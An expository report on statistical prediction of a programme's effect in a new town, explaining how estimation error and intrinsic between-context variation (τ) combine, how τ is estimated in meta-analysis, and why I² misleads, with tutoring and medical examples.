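# Estimation Error and Intrinsic Variation in Predicting an Effect in a New Context

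## What is being predicted, and which spreads are involved

Suppose researchers try a tutoring programme in six towns. In each town they draw lots to decide which pupils get a tutor and which continue with ordinary lessons, and at the end of the year they compare the two groups' test scores. The mayor of a seventh town, which hasn't tried the programme, wants to know what effect it would have there. Predicting a treatment's effect in a new place from its effects in other places is a standard problem in statistics and the theory of evidence. Economists discuss it as external validity. Medical statisticians meet it when they interpret a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials.

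A prediction of this kind can miss for two reasons. The researchers know the average effect across towns only roughly, since they have a handful of trials with a limited number of pupils in each, and more trials would cure that. But towns also really differ, so the effect in the seventh town may sit well above or below the average even if someone knew the average perfectly. More trials of the same kind do nothing about that. (The variance of the prediction's error is the sum of a part for each.)

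The mayor's situation is common. In the Personalized Learning Initiative, a trial of intensive tutoring in American schools, researchers had randomised more than 27,000 students across eight sites by the time of the University of Chicago Education Lab and MDRC's *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*. The sites included large and small districts, a whole state and a charter-school network. Phone tutoring has been tested across countries. A trial in Botswana early in the covid-19 pandemic found a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, and researchers then repeated it in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues present those five trials in *Building resilient education systems*. The average gain in them was 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations, according to Youth Impact in *Africa and Asia Successful Global Tutoring Experiences ConnectEd*. A forecast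 based on Botswana alone would have been less than half the later result. Part of the gap may be due to chance in the Botswana estimate and part to a real difference between countries, but the two averages alone aren't enough to tell how much is due to each.

(The unit needs a word. Education researchers usually measure an effect in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.25 would lift a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 60th percentile.)

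### Effects, estimates and contexts

The effect of tutoring on a pupil is the difference between the score the pupil would get with a tutor and the score the same pupil would get without one. Nobody can calculate this difference, because each pupil either has a tutor or doesn't, so only one of the two scores ever exists. But random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect. As Raudenbush and Bloom (2015) explain in *Learning About and From a Distribution of Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials*, it makes both the tutored and the untutored pupils representative of all the eligible pupils in town, so the difference between the two groups' mean scores is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

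That average effect in one context is the *true effect*, written θ. It is what a trial with an unlimited number of pupils would show. A *context* is a combination of place, time and setting, so the same town ten years later counts as a new one. θ depends on who lives in the town as well as how its schools work. *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization* (2026) points out that an effect defined for a site's participants includes both the make-up of the group and the setting.

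The six towns with trials are *reference contexts* and the mayor's town is the *target context*. Both terms come from Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii's *From Local to Global* (2018), an economics paper on using one country's census to predict effects in another's. Researchers have outcomes for treated and untreated people in a reference context, but at most a description of the people and the place in the target context.

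A real trial has a limited number of pupils, so its estimate, θ̂, differs from θ by chance. The *trial standard error*, σ, is the typical size of that difference. If half of n pupils get a tutor and scores have a standard deviation of s in each group, σ = 2s/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many pupils. With s equal to 1, the standard error is 0.20 for a trial with 100 pupils and 0.10 for one with 400.

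Here are invented results for the six towns. The last column is one that no researcher ever gets to see.

| Town | Pupils in trial | Estimated effect | Trial standard error | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 100 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 400 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| D | 100 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| E | 400 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| F | 100 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

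### Four spreads that are easy to confuse

Scores vary between individual pupils, with or without tutoring. In the units above, this spread is 1 by construction, far larger than any of the effects. It matters here only because it increases a trial's standard error, so a trial needs more pupils to reach the same precision when scores vary more.

*Effects between individuals.* Tutoring may do a lot for one pupil and nothing for the next. This spread is real but mostly hidden. Raudenbush and Bloom show why with a little algebra. If a pupil's score with a tutor is the score without one plus the effect B, then

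Var(score with tutor) − Var(score without) = Var(B) + 2 Cov(score without, B).

A trial gives both variances on the left, but separating the two terms on the right would require both scores for the same pupil. Suppose the effect varies between pupils with a standard deviation of 0.4 and tends to be larger for weaker pupils, with a correlation of −0.2 between effect and untutored score. Then Var(B) is 0.16 and twice the covariance is −0.16, so tutored and untutored scores have the same variance, and comparing the two variances would not reveal that the effect varies. If the two variances do differ, the effect must vary.

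*Estimates between contexts.* The estimated effects in the table range from 0.02 to 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Readers of a meta-analysis look at this spread.

The true effects vary between contexts, from 0.10 to 0.40 in the table. Their standard deviation, 0.10, is the *intrinsic variation*, τ.

The mayor needs the last of these, τ, which describes how far towns' true average effects typically fall from their overall average. She is asking about the average effect in her own town, which is one more true effect of the same sort as the six in the final column. The spread of effects between pupils would matter to a head teacher choosing whom to tutor, or to a parent, but it can be very large even when τ is zero, for example if every town has the same mix of pupils and the same kind of schools. When towns differ in their mix of pupils, some of the variation between pupils becomes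 variation between towns.

The estimates are more spread out than the true effects because each estimate is a true effect plus a sampling error. The error is unrelated to the true effect, so their variances add. In the table, the variance of the true effects is 0.01 and the average squared standard error is 0.025. These sum to 0.035, which gives a standard deviation of 0.19. Raudenbush and Bloom warn that the spread of raw site estimates can "grossly exaggerate" the spread of true effects, and that it also distorts the ranking of sites, because the smallest trials tend to produce the most extreme results. In the table, town B looks like the most successful site and town D looks like a failure, but both had 100 pupils in the trial and have true effects close to the average.

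The estimates spread more widely than the true effects only on average over repeated trials. With six towns, the errors may cancel some of the real differences, leaving the estimates closer together than the true effects. This makes τ harder to measure, but *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites* concludes that, under suitable conditions, researchers can recover τ from enough sites even when the estimate for each site stays noisy.

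Larger trials reduce the excess spread caused by estimation error, but they don't reduce τ, the spread of true effects across settings. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) points out that even if every trial had infinitely many patients, the results would still differ wherever the treatment worked better in some settings than in others.

### The random-effects model

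Statisticians put all this into two lines. For context number j,

θ̂ⱼ given θⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, σⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) stands for a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean a and variance b. In the upper line, a trial's estimate θ̂ⱼ falls around the true effect θⱼ in its context, with a typical error of σⱼ. In the lower line, true effects fall around an average, μ, with a standard deviation of τ. Together, the two lines imply that the estimates have mean μ and variance σⱼ² + τ², the sum just worked out by hand. This is the *random-effects model*. *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) lists its assumptions: the trials are independent, both distributions are normal, and each σⱼ is known. Analysts treat σⱼ as known by convention, although they estimate it too. If τ is zero, every context has the same true effect, and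 the model reduces to the simpler *common-effect* model.

"Random" is slightly misleading here, because nobody chose the six towns at random. Raudenbush and Bloom concede that evaluators can rarely draw a random sample of sites. They mostly work with sites that agree to take part, and then think of those sites as representing a wider population of similar places. Treating the mayor's town as another member of that population requires a further assumption, exchangeability, which can fail.

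The average μ also depends on how contexts are weighted. The model as written counts each context once, which suits a mayor asking about one town. A minister who wants to know the gain per pupil nationwide would weight each town by its number of pupils. Raudenbush and Bloom point out that the two averages differ whenever effects are correlated with size, as they are in tutoring. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations in programmes for fewer than 100 students, against 0.14 in programmes for 1,000 or more. By their rough calculation, only about a fifth of American school districts are big enough to run a programme of the larger size, but those districts teach about three quarters of all public school students. An average over districts would therefore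 be very different from an average over students.

Meta-analysts usually write τ for the standard deviation between contexts, as this report does, but some economists and biostatisticians use τ for the effect itself. Dehejia and colleagues, who do so, define "intrinsic variation" as the gap between the effect that arises in a target and the effect one would expect there from its measured characteristics. In this report, τ is the typical size of such gaps. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, combine four trials to predict how patients in a new health system would respond to one antidepressant rather than another. They swap the letters, using τ for the effect and θ² for its variance between settings. The symbol σ also varies in meaning. Raudenbush and Bloom use it for the spread of individual outcomes and write V for the squared trial standard error.

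### The average effect and the effect here

The mean of 100 rolls of a fair die has a standard error of about 0.17. After 10,000 rolls the standard error is about 0.017, so there is very little doubt that the long-run average is 3.5. But the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6. The standard deviation of a single roll is 1.7, and more rolls do not reduce it.

In the die analogy, the average effect μ is the mean roll of 3.5, the standard deviation of effects across contexts τ is the die's standard deviation of 1.7, and the effect in the mayor's town is the next roll. Her position is somewhat worse than that of a gambler with a known die, because each trial gives only an imprecise estimate of the effect in its own context, and she doesn't know the distribution the effects come from.

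Riley and colleagues show how much the range for an average effect can differ from the range for the effect in a new setting. They made up two sets of ten trials of the same blood-pressure drug. In both, the pooled effect is −0.33 in standardised units (negative is good), and the 95% confidence interval, a range for the average effect, runs from −0.48 to −0.18. In one set, the results vary no more than chance would produce, so a single effect fits every setting and the confidence interval also applies to a new clinic. In the other, 71% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the trials. A doctor who wants a range for the effect in a new clinic then needs a prediction interval, which runs from −0.76 to 0.09. There is little doubt that the drug works on average, but it may not work at all in some clinics.

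Readers do confuse the two. Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane systematic reviews of medical evidence, all using a random-effects model. None correctly interpreted the pooled result as an average over differing effects.

The mayor could make the same mistake with the tutoring literature. Across all 265 trials, Kraft and colleagues put the average at 0.42 standard deviations, a very large effect for a school programme. Their prediction interval for an individual programme runs from −0.31 to 1.16, so a new one might do harm. But some of that width comes from differences between programmes rather than between places. The trials cover 340 different tutoring interventions, in reading and in mathematics, for six-year-olds and for teenagers, with tutors ranging from teachers to other pupils. The mayor has one particular programme in mind, and its effects would probably differ less across six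 towns that tried it. She can learn how much less only from places that ran it.

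## Why a prediction for a new context has two sources of error

Suppose all six towns ran exactly the programme the mayor has in mind, and she uses the average of their results as her forecast. The typical size of her forecast error follows from the random-effects model and a rule for adding variances.

### Splitting the error

Call the true effect in the mayor's town θ₀, and call the average that researchers estimate from the reference towns μ̂. The error of the forecast is θ₀ − μ̂. Subtracting the true overall average μ from both terms changes nothing, and gives

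θ₀ − μ̂ = (θ₀ − μ) − (μ̂ − μ)

The bracket with θ₀ is the difference between the effect in the mayor's town and the average effect. In the random-effects model, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The bracket with μ̂ is the error in the researchers' estimate of the average effect, and its standard deviation is the *estimation standard error* (SE). Suppose the average effect is 0.20, the researchers estimate it as 0.23 from the trials, and the effect in the mayor's town is 0.12. The forecast is then too high by 0.11, with 0.08 of that because her town gains less than the average town and 0.03 because the estimate of the average effect was too high.

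For any two random quantities A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and when the covariance is zero, the variance of the forecast error is

Var(θ₀ − μ̂) = τ² + SE²

The minus sign between the brackets makes no difference, because reversing the sign of a mistake doesn't change its typical size.

The covariance is zero if the researchers' error in estimating the average is unrelated to whatever is special about the mayor's town. Dehejia and colleagues give two grounds for assuming this. The forecast uses no outcomes from the target, and the reason this place became the target is unrelated to its effect after accounting for its measured characteristics. The second ground is an assumption about the world, and it may fail if the mayor is considering tutoring because her schools are unusually bad. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects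 meta-analysis*, derive the same sum for a new medical study. They add that it is exact only if the analyst knows τ, which is never known in practice.

### How the estimation standard error shrinks

Suppose K towns have each run a trial with the same trial standard error σ, and μ̂ is the plain average of the K estimates. Under the random-effects model, each estimate has variance τ² + σ². The sum of K independent estimates has variance K(τ² + σ²). Dividing the sum by K, to get the average, divides its variance by K². That leaves

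SE² = (τ² + σ²)/K

and the variance of the forecast error becomes

τ² + (τ² + σ²)/K

As K grows, the fraction goes to zero and τ² does not change. Making each trial larger has a more limited effect. With unlimited pupils in every trial, σ is zero but the fraction is still τ²/K, because the trials cover only K towns.

When trials differ in size, analysts weight each one by 1/(τ² + σⱼ²), and SE² is one divided by the sum of the weights. For the six invented towns in the earlier table, with τ at 0.10, the three larger trials each get a weight of 50 and the three smaller ones 20. The weighted average is 0.22, with a standard error of 0.07. The mayor's forecast is therefore 0.22, and adding τ² to SE² and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.12. About two thirds of the variance of that error comes from τ.

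The pattern is easier to see when all trials are equally precise, so the table uses a standard error of 0.06 for every trial, which takes about 1,100 pupils per trial. The average effect is 0.20 and τ is 0.10. The total in the table is the square root of τ² + SE².

| Trials (K) | Pupils in all | Estimation standard error | Total prediction standard deviation | Estimation's share of the variance |
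|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,600 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 21% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 0.026 | 0.103 | 6% |
| 200 | 220,000 | 0.008 | 0.100 | under 1% |

Going from 5 trials to 200 makes the average more than six times as precise, but it makes the forecast for one new town only about 11% more precise. Even with 200 trials, about one town in six has a true effect below 0.10, half the average, and the mayor cannot tell from the average whether her town is one of them.

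Unlimited trial sizes reduce the total even less. With 20 towns and infinitely many pupils in each, it falls from 0.103 to 0.1025. With five towns it falls from 0.113 to 0.110, and adding two more towns with trials of ordinary size would have reduced it slightly more. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) makes the general point that when effects depend on characteristics of the site, the data would often not determine a single value for a new site, even if researchers knew the average effect in every source site exactly.

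There is a practical lesson in this for anyone planning trials. The sampling part of SE², σ²/K, depends only on the total number of pupils, N: with scores in the usual units it equals 4/N, however many towns share them. The other part, τ²/K, falls with every extra town. So 22,000 pupils give an estimation standard error of 0.047 in 5 towns, 0.026 in 20 and 0.017 in 100. (A hundred towns also cost a lot more to organise, and the calculation ignores that.)

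Estimation error can be larger than the real variation between towns. SE² exceeds τ² when K − 1 is smaller than σ²/τ². If τ were only 0.02 in the example, σ²/τ² would be 9, and uncertainty about the average would be the larger source of error in any collection of fewer than ten trials. With τ at 0.10, the ratio is 0.36, and real differences between towns are the larger source with two or more trials.

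Some real meta-analyses resemble the second case. Riley and colleagues re-analysed 22 estimates of the effect of antidepressants on pain in fibromyalgia, a chronic pain disorder. The average effect was −0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to −0.30, which implies an estimation standard error of about 0.064. The estimated τ was 0.18. By the formula, the typical error for a new setting is 0.19, and τ² makes up 89% of its variance. Unlimited further trials would reduce the typical error only to 0.18. In another of their examples, 12 trials of inpatient rehabilitation for elderly patients, τ² makes up 84% of the variance by the same calculation.

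### Why τ² isn't divided by anything

Some reference towns gain more than the average and others gain less, and these differences nearly cancel when we average over many towns to get μ̂. The mayor's town is a single town, so its own difference from the average does not cancel.

A minister who plans to introduce the programme in 50 new towns, and cares only about the average gain per town, can make a more accurate forecast than the mayor. The 50 towns' departures from the mean effect partly cancel, so they contribute τ²/50 to the variance instead of τ². With the same 20 earlier trials and the numbers above, her typical forecast error is 0.030, against 0.103 for the mayor. Estimation error accounts for more than three quarters of the minister's variance, so another 50 trials would reduce her typical error considerably but the mayor's very little.

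Dehejia and colleagues predict the effect in one census sample at a time, the target, using many others as references. When the references are numerous and large, nearly all the remaining prediction error is the difference between the target's effect and the effect expected from its characteristics. The variance of this difference does not shrink as experiments accumulate, because they only ever select one target, "hence the term" intrinsic variation. They also describe their predictor as asymptotically unbiased but not consistent. With enough data, its errors average out to zero over all the targets one might have picked, but the error for any one target doesn't go away.

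They compare this to forecasting a single new observation from a regression. Suppose a paediatrician fits a line that predicts children's height at age ten from the height of their parents. With 100,000 children she knows the line almost perfectly, and she can still be several centimetres out for the next child, because children with equally tall parents aren't equally tall. For a regression with one explanatory variable x, the variance of the forecast error is

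s² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where s is the scatter of children around the line, n is the number of children in the data and x₀ is the value for the new child. The 1 is the new child's own scatter. The other two terms are uncertainty about the line, and both shrink as n grows. Drop x and take every trial to be unlimited in size, and the formula for the mayor's town has the same shape: τ² × [1 + 1/K].

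Two features of regression carry over to predicting a town's effect. The scatter s depends on what the paediatrician has measured, and would be smaller if she also knew each child's height at age five. The last term in the brackets grows as x₀ moves away from the middle of the data, just as researchers know less about a town that is unlike the ones with trials. The comparison is imperfect because the paediatrician measures each child's height almost exactly, whereas researchers estimate each town's effect from a trial with sampling error, which is the source of the extra σ²/K.

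τ depends on what the researchers know about the contexts, so it is not a fixed property of tutoring, as "intrinsic" could suggest. Dehejia and colleagues explain that τ is a function of "the amount of variation left unexplained by the covariates".

Everything so far concerns the *true* effect in the target. If the mayor runs a trial and compares its result with the forecast, the trial's own sampling error adds to the gap, whose variance is then τ² + SE² + σ². With 20 earlier trials and a local trial of 1,100 pupils, the typical gap is 0.12. With a local trial of 100 pupils it is 0.23, so a sound forecast can differ from the local result by more than the average effect. Higgins and colleagues think that a range for the true effect is usually more relevant, and that a range for the next trial's estimate may only be useful to someone designing that trial. But anyone who tests forecasts against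 real results observes a gap that includes all three terms.

### What each kind of extra data does

| Extra data | Estimation standard error | Intrinsic variation |
|---|---|---|
| More people in each trial | Falls, but never below τ/√K | No change |
| More contexts | Falls towards zero | No change, though researchers can measure it better |
| More covariates | Can rise, since researchers estimate more coefficients from the same trials | Falls if the covariates predict where effects are larger |
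| A trial in the target itself | Matters less, because the forecast relies less on the average | τ stays the same, but the trial measures the target's own departure from the average |

A covariate that explained half the variance of the true effects would cut τ from 0.10 to 0.07, which more trials alone could not do.

Unlike data from other contexts, data from the target are direct evidence about θ₀. Higgins and colleagues describe how to combine a context's own result with the average of all contexts. If the errors all have the same size, the best linear estimate gives the average a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²) and the local result the remainder. With 20 trials elsewhere and 1,100 pupils in her own, the mayor should give the average a quarter of the weight, and allowing for the uncertainty in the average hardly changes this. If her trial shows a gain of 0.05 and the others average 0.20, her best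 estimate is 0.09.

The typical error of that estimate is 0.052, compared with 0.103 without the local trial. Running another 180 trials in other towns instead would have reduced the error only to 0.100. A small local trial helps much less. With 100 pupils, the local result gets only about a fifth of the weight, and the typical error is still 0.092.

The local trial also breaks the independence that the derivation relied on, which can mislead researchers who test a forecasting method on old data. Suppose they average five trials and check the average against the true effect in one of the same five towns. That town's departure is part of the average, so the two brackets are positively correlated and the typical error is 0.093, compared with 0.113 for a town outside the five. To avoid understating their method's error, Dehejia and colleagues leave each context out of the data when they predict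 its effect.

### Whether more trials must help

More trials reduce the error in estimating the average effect, but they do not reduce τ, the standard deviation of true effects across settings. A science can therefore accumulate two hundred trials and predict the next case hardly better than it did with twenty. Higgins and colleagues took eight real trials of human albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients. The trials' results varied no more than expected by chance. They then constructed 80 artificial studies with widely scattered effects but the same estimated average and standard error. If all the trials in both sets were equally precise, τ in the 80 studies would have to be three times the standard error of a single trial for the standard errors of the two averages to match. A forecast for a new setting would then be about 8.5 times as uncertain from the 80 studies as from the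 eight, even though there are ten times as many of them.

More trials do improve researchers' *estimate* of τ, which is perhaps the main thing the mayor gains from them. In the worked example, τ² is 0.010, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.0096 with five trials, 0.0044 with 20 and 0.0014 with 200. With five trials, the standard error is nearly as large as τ² itself, so the mayor can't really tell whether towns differ a lot or hardly at all. Real collections of modest size have the same problem. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies comparing people with eating disorders and healthy people on a test of switching between tasks. The average difference was 0.36, and the 95% range for τ ran from practically zero to 0.44.

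Uncertainty about τ affects both terms of the formula τ² + SE², because SE² also depends on τ². The formula ignores this uncertainty, so a forecaster with few trials who plugs in an estimate of τ can badly misjudge how uncertain her prediction is. In the simulations in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025), ranges that ignored uncertainty about τ typically contained new effects less often than intended. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) traces the failures of conventional ranges to the same cause. This problem fades as trials accumulate. The mayor's range may then narrow if the first few trials overstated τ, or widen if they understated it.

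More trials can also reduce τ indirectly, because researchers need enough towns to compare before they can find out which characteristics go with larger effects. Cochrane, whose reviews of medical evidence Riley and colleagues examined, repeats the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in the analysis, and warns that ten will be too few if the characteristic is unevenly spread across them. By that rule, five trials are too few to analyze any characteristic, 20 allow two and 200 allow 20. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* notes that studies often have fewer sites than site-level variables, in which case the data typically can't determine the variables' coefficients. More trials reduce τ in this way only if someone has recorded the relevant characteristics of each town. Without records of class sizes, tutors' training or pupils' starting level,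 τ stays at 0.10 even after 200 trials.

Running better trials, rather than more of them, can also reduce the measured spread. Higgins and colleagues split the effect that a study evaluates into the effect it would find without flaws and a bias from its design or conduct. Biases that differ from study to study add to the spread. Suppose the measured τ is 0.10 and biases that are unrelated to the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.06. Then the towns' true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.08, since 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.10², and the mayor should use 0.08. In practice, as Higgins and colleagues concede, it is hard to tell biases apart from real differences between settings.

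## Measuring how much true effects differ between contexts

The formula for the mayor's forecast error contains τ², but researchers can't observe τ directly. The spread of the trials' estimates overstates τ because it includes sampling error. Researchers can use the trials' standard errors to estimate how much spread sampling error should produce, subtract it, and treat the rest as variation in true effects.

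### Subtracting the sampling noise

Suppose five towns have run the programme with about 1,100 pupils each, so each trial has a standard error of 0.06. The estimated effects are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.20. The squared distances from the mean sum to 0.065. Dividing this sum by 4, one less than the number of trials, gives an observed variance of 0.01625.

Under the random-effects model this variance is on average τ² + σ², and σ² here is 0.0036. So

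estimated τ² = observed variance − average sampling variance = 0.01625 − 0.0036 = 0.01265

and the estimate of τ is the square root, 0.11.

The same steps work on the six invented towns from the first table, where half the trials had only 100 pupils. Their estimates have a variance of 0.037, and the average squared standard error is 0.025. Subtracting leaves 0.012, which again gives a τ of 0.11. The true value was 0.10, but luck played a large part in the close match because two thirds of the observed variance was noise.

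Meta-analysts usually reach τ² by way of Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances from the weighted mean after dividing each by its trial's squared standard error:

Q = Σ (θ̂ⱼ − μ̂)² / σⱼ² = 0.065 / 0.0036 = 18.1

If the true effects were identical, Q would average K − 1, here 4, which statisticians call its degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a Q of 18.1 or more about once in 800 sets of five trials. The DerSimonian-Laird formula, from 1986, turns the excess of Q over its degrees of freedom into a variance:

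τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ² / Σwⱼ), where wⱼ = 1/σⱼ²

Each weight here is 278, so the denominator is 1,389 − 278 = 1,111, and 14.06/1,111 is 0.01265 again. The formula is equivalent to the subtraction when all trials are equally precise, and otherwise it gives more weight to the larger trials.

### Why I² does not measure the variation

Most published meta-analyses report I², the share of the observed variance that is not sampling noise:

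I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = (Q − (K − 1)) / Q

For the five trials, I² is 78%. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) gives the customary reading, in which 25% is small, 50% medium and 75% large. By that scale, the effects differ a lot between the five towns. But I² also depends on the size of the trials. If each trial had ten times as many pupils, σ² would fall to 0.00036 and I² would rise to 97%, although the true effects would differ between towns as much as before.

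| Pupils per trial | Trial standard error | τ | I² | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 26% | 1.2 |
| 1,100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 78% | 2.1 |
| 11,000 | 0.019 | 0.11 | 97% | 6.0 |

(H, in the last column, is the square root of (τ² + σ²)/σ². It is the factor by which one would have to multiply a trial's standard error to allow for the differences between contexts, and it has the same defect.)

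The mayor wants to know whether her town might gain 0.10 or 0.30, and only τ is in the same units as those gains. If the trials had 100 pupils each, an I² of 78% would correspond to a τ of 0.37. The chapter *Heterogeneity*, from Borenstein's guide to mistakes in meta-analysis, describes 17 studies of methylphenidate for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The average gain in cognitive function was 0.50 standard deviations, and I² was 47%, a little under "medium". The estimated τ² was 0.039, which makes τ about 0.20, so the drug does almost nothing in some populations and a great deal in others. In another example, on the effect of a class of diabetes drugs on blood pressure, I² was 99%. An I² that high could occur whether the true effects differed by a tenth of a millimetre of mercury or by ten millimetres. In this case τ was 1.7 millimetres, and the average fall in blood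 pressure was 0.5.

Q and its p-value are also poor measures of how much true effects differ. The p-value can be tiny when the differences are trivial, if the trials are large enough, and it can be large when the differences are large, if the trials are small. In the six invented towns, the true effects run from 0.10 to 0.40, yet Q is 8.4 on 5 degrees of freedom, a value that would be exceeded about one time in seven if the true effects were all equal.

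### How uncertain τ is when there are few trials

Under the random-effects model with equal standard errors, 0.065 divided by the true τ² + σ² follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The values of τ that fit the data therefore have a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.36. The mayor can more or less rely on the average if τ is 0.05, but it gives her almost no information if τ is 0.36.

With 200 trials and the same observed variance, the range would narrow to 0.10–0.13. For the six towns, whose trials were smaller, the range is 0–0.44.

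The subtraction often gives a negative number, because the estimates happen to lie closer together than we would expect from their standard errors. A variance can't be negative, so analysts report zero. With five trials of 100 pupils each, this happens 48% of the time when the true τ is 0.10 and 59% of the time when it is zero. An estimate of zero from such trials is therefore almost no evidence that towns are alike, and *Heterogeneity* warns against reading it that way.

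Replacing negative values with zero also distorts collections of estimates. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the uncorrected estimates of τ² from many sets of five small trials average zero. Replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average to about 0.011, which is what one would expect if τ were 0.10. Holzmeister and colleagues warn of this upward bias in their own data, where 19 of 70 estimates were exactly zero. The problem also appears in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022), which lists 40 estimates of τ with a median of zero and a mean of 0.21, mostly because of a single outlier. Neither the median nor the mean is much use as a guess at a typical τ.

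Better estimators help somewhat. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) describes the DerSimonian-Laird estimator as the most popular but rather biased, and recommends restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which balances bias against precision. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the values of μ and τ² that make the observed estimates most probable. Its estimate of τ² comes out too low because the five estimates lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. For the five trials it gives a τ of 0.097, while REML, which corrects for having estimated the mean, gives 0.11 again.

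When trials differ in precision there is no such shortcut, since the best weights depend on τ² and the best τ² depends on the weights. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes the usual computation, in which a program tries successive values of τ², recalculates the weighted mean each time, and stops where the restricted likelihood peaks. REML still returns zero if the peak is at a negative τ², and it cannot make up for the limited information in five trials.

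Estimating τ from only two trials is extremely difficult. In simulations, *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) found that the DerSimonian-Laird method overestimated τ when its true value was 0 or 0.1 and underestimated it when the true value was 0.5 or 1. The overestimation occurs because the method sets negative variance estimates to zero. Part of the underestimation comes from taking the square root of the variance estimate, because the average of the square roots of a noisy estimate is lower than the square root of its average.

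Bayesian methods add outside information through a prior, a distribution that expresses which values of τ seem plausible before the trials. The analyst updates the prior with the data to get a new distribution for τ. *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide et al., 2018) explains that the analyst can then average over the plausible values of τ instead of using a single value.

The drawback is that with few trials the estimate of τ depends heavily on the prior. A common choice is the half-normal, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it puts 95% of its weight on values of τ below 0.98. Applied to the five trials, it gives a median for τ of 0.14 and a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.42. With a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the weight below 0.20, the same data give a median of 0.10 and a range of 0.04 to 0.21, so the upper end is half as high.

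*Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) uses half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1 for log odds ratios, which measure effects on yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery. A τ of 0.5 would be very large for test scores, so an education researcher who borrowed those scales would unintentionally assume a lot of variation. The paper also recommends informative priors where solid information exists. For tutoring, that information would have to come from trials of similar programmes in many places.

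### Many sites with few people in each

Some trials cover far more than five places but include only a few people in each. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (de Chaisemartin and Deeb, 2026) counts 12 such experiments in one economics journal between 2014 and 2016. The median experiment had 46 sites and 15 units per site. With so few units, the estimate for any one site is too imprecise to be of much use.

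Their estimator is the subtraction from the five-town example, applied to sites. The researcher computes each site's difference in mean outcomes and the usual estimate of its sampling variance, then subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the differences. Each site needs at least two people in each group, because the spread of outcomes can't be estimated from one person. The effects don't have to follow a bell curve. Individual sites' variance estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average, because their errors then cancel as the number of sites grows.

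This method relies on a lottery within each site and on treating the people there as a random draw from a larger local population. If a researcher instead treats the participants as a fixed group and only the lottery as random, the usual formula for the sampling variance generally gives too large a value, so subtracting it tends to understate τ.

De Chaisemartin and Deeb apply the method to a French experiment in which 216 public employment offices randomly assigned 43,977 job seekers to ordinary services, intensive counselling from the public service, or intensive counselling from a private firm. Offering public counselling raised the share in work six months later by 2.4 percentage points on average, and offering private counselling raised it by 1.9 points. The standard deviations of these effects across offices were 9.2 and 8.5 points, about four times the averages. If office effects follow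 a bell curve, offering public counselling lowered employment in roughly four offices out of ten.

Even with 200 offices, though, τ is fairly uncertain. For public counselling, with an average of about 36 people per office, the 95% range for τ is roughly 3 to 13 points, based on the standard error of the estimated variance. For the private programme, with about 170 people per office, it is 5 to 11 points. Both programmes worked better in the same offices despite having different providers, which suggests that part of the variation comes from the places and their job seekers.

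In *Identifying and Measuring Treatment-Effect Heterogeneity across Sites through Within-Site Randomization*, Takahiro Hoshino examines what a trial must include for researchers to measure τ, which measures how much true effects differ between sites. Many trials assign whole villages to get a programme or not. Suppose that in one world, half the villages would score 1 with or without the programme and half would score 0 either way, so the effect is zero everywhere. In another world, half would score 1 with the programme and 0 without it, and the rest would do the reverse, so the effect is +1 or −1. In both worlds, half of the treated villages and half of the untreated ones score 1. Researchers couldn't tell the two worlds apart however many villages they studied, yet τ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. To measure τ without further assumptions, they need both treated and untreated people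 in at least some villages.

Hoshino removes the noise by multiplying the scores of different participants. Squaring a noisy estimate of a village's effect gives a number that is too large on average by the sampling variance, because the error is multiplied by itself. The errors of two participants are independent, so their product averages zero. Averaging over all such pairs estimates the square of the true effect without the excess, which is equivalent to subtracting the sampling variance.

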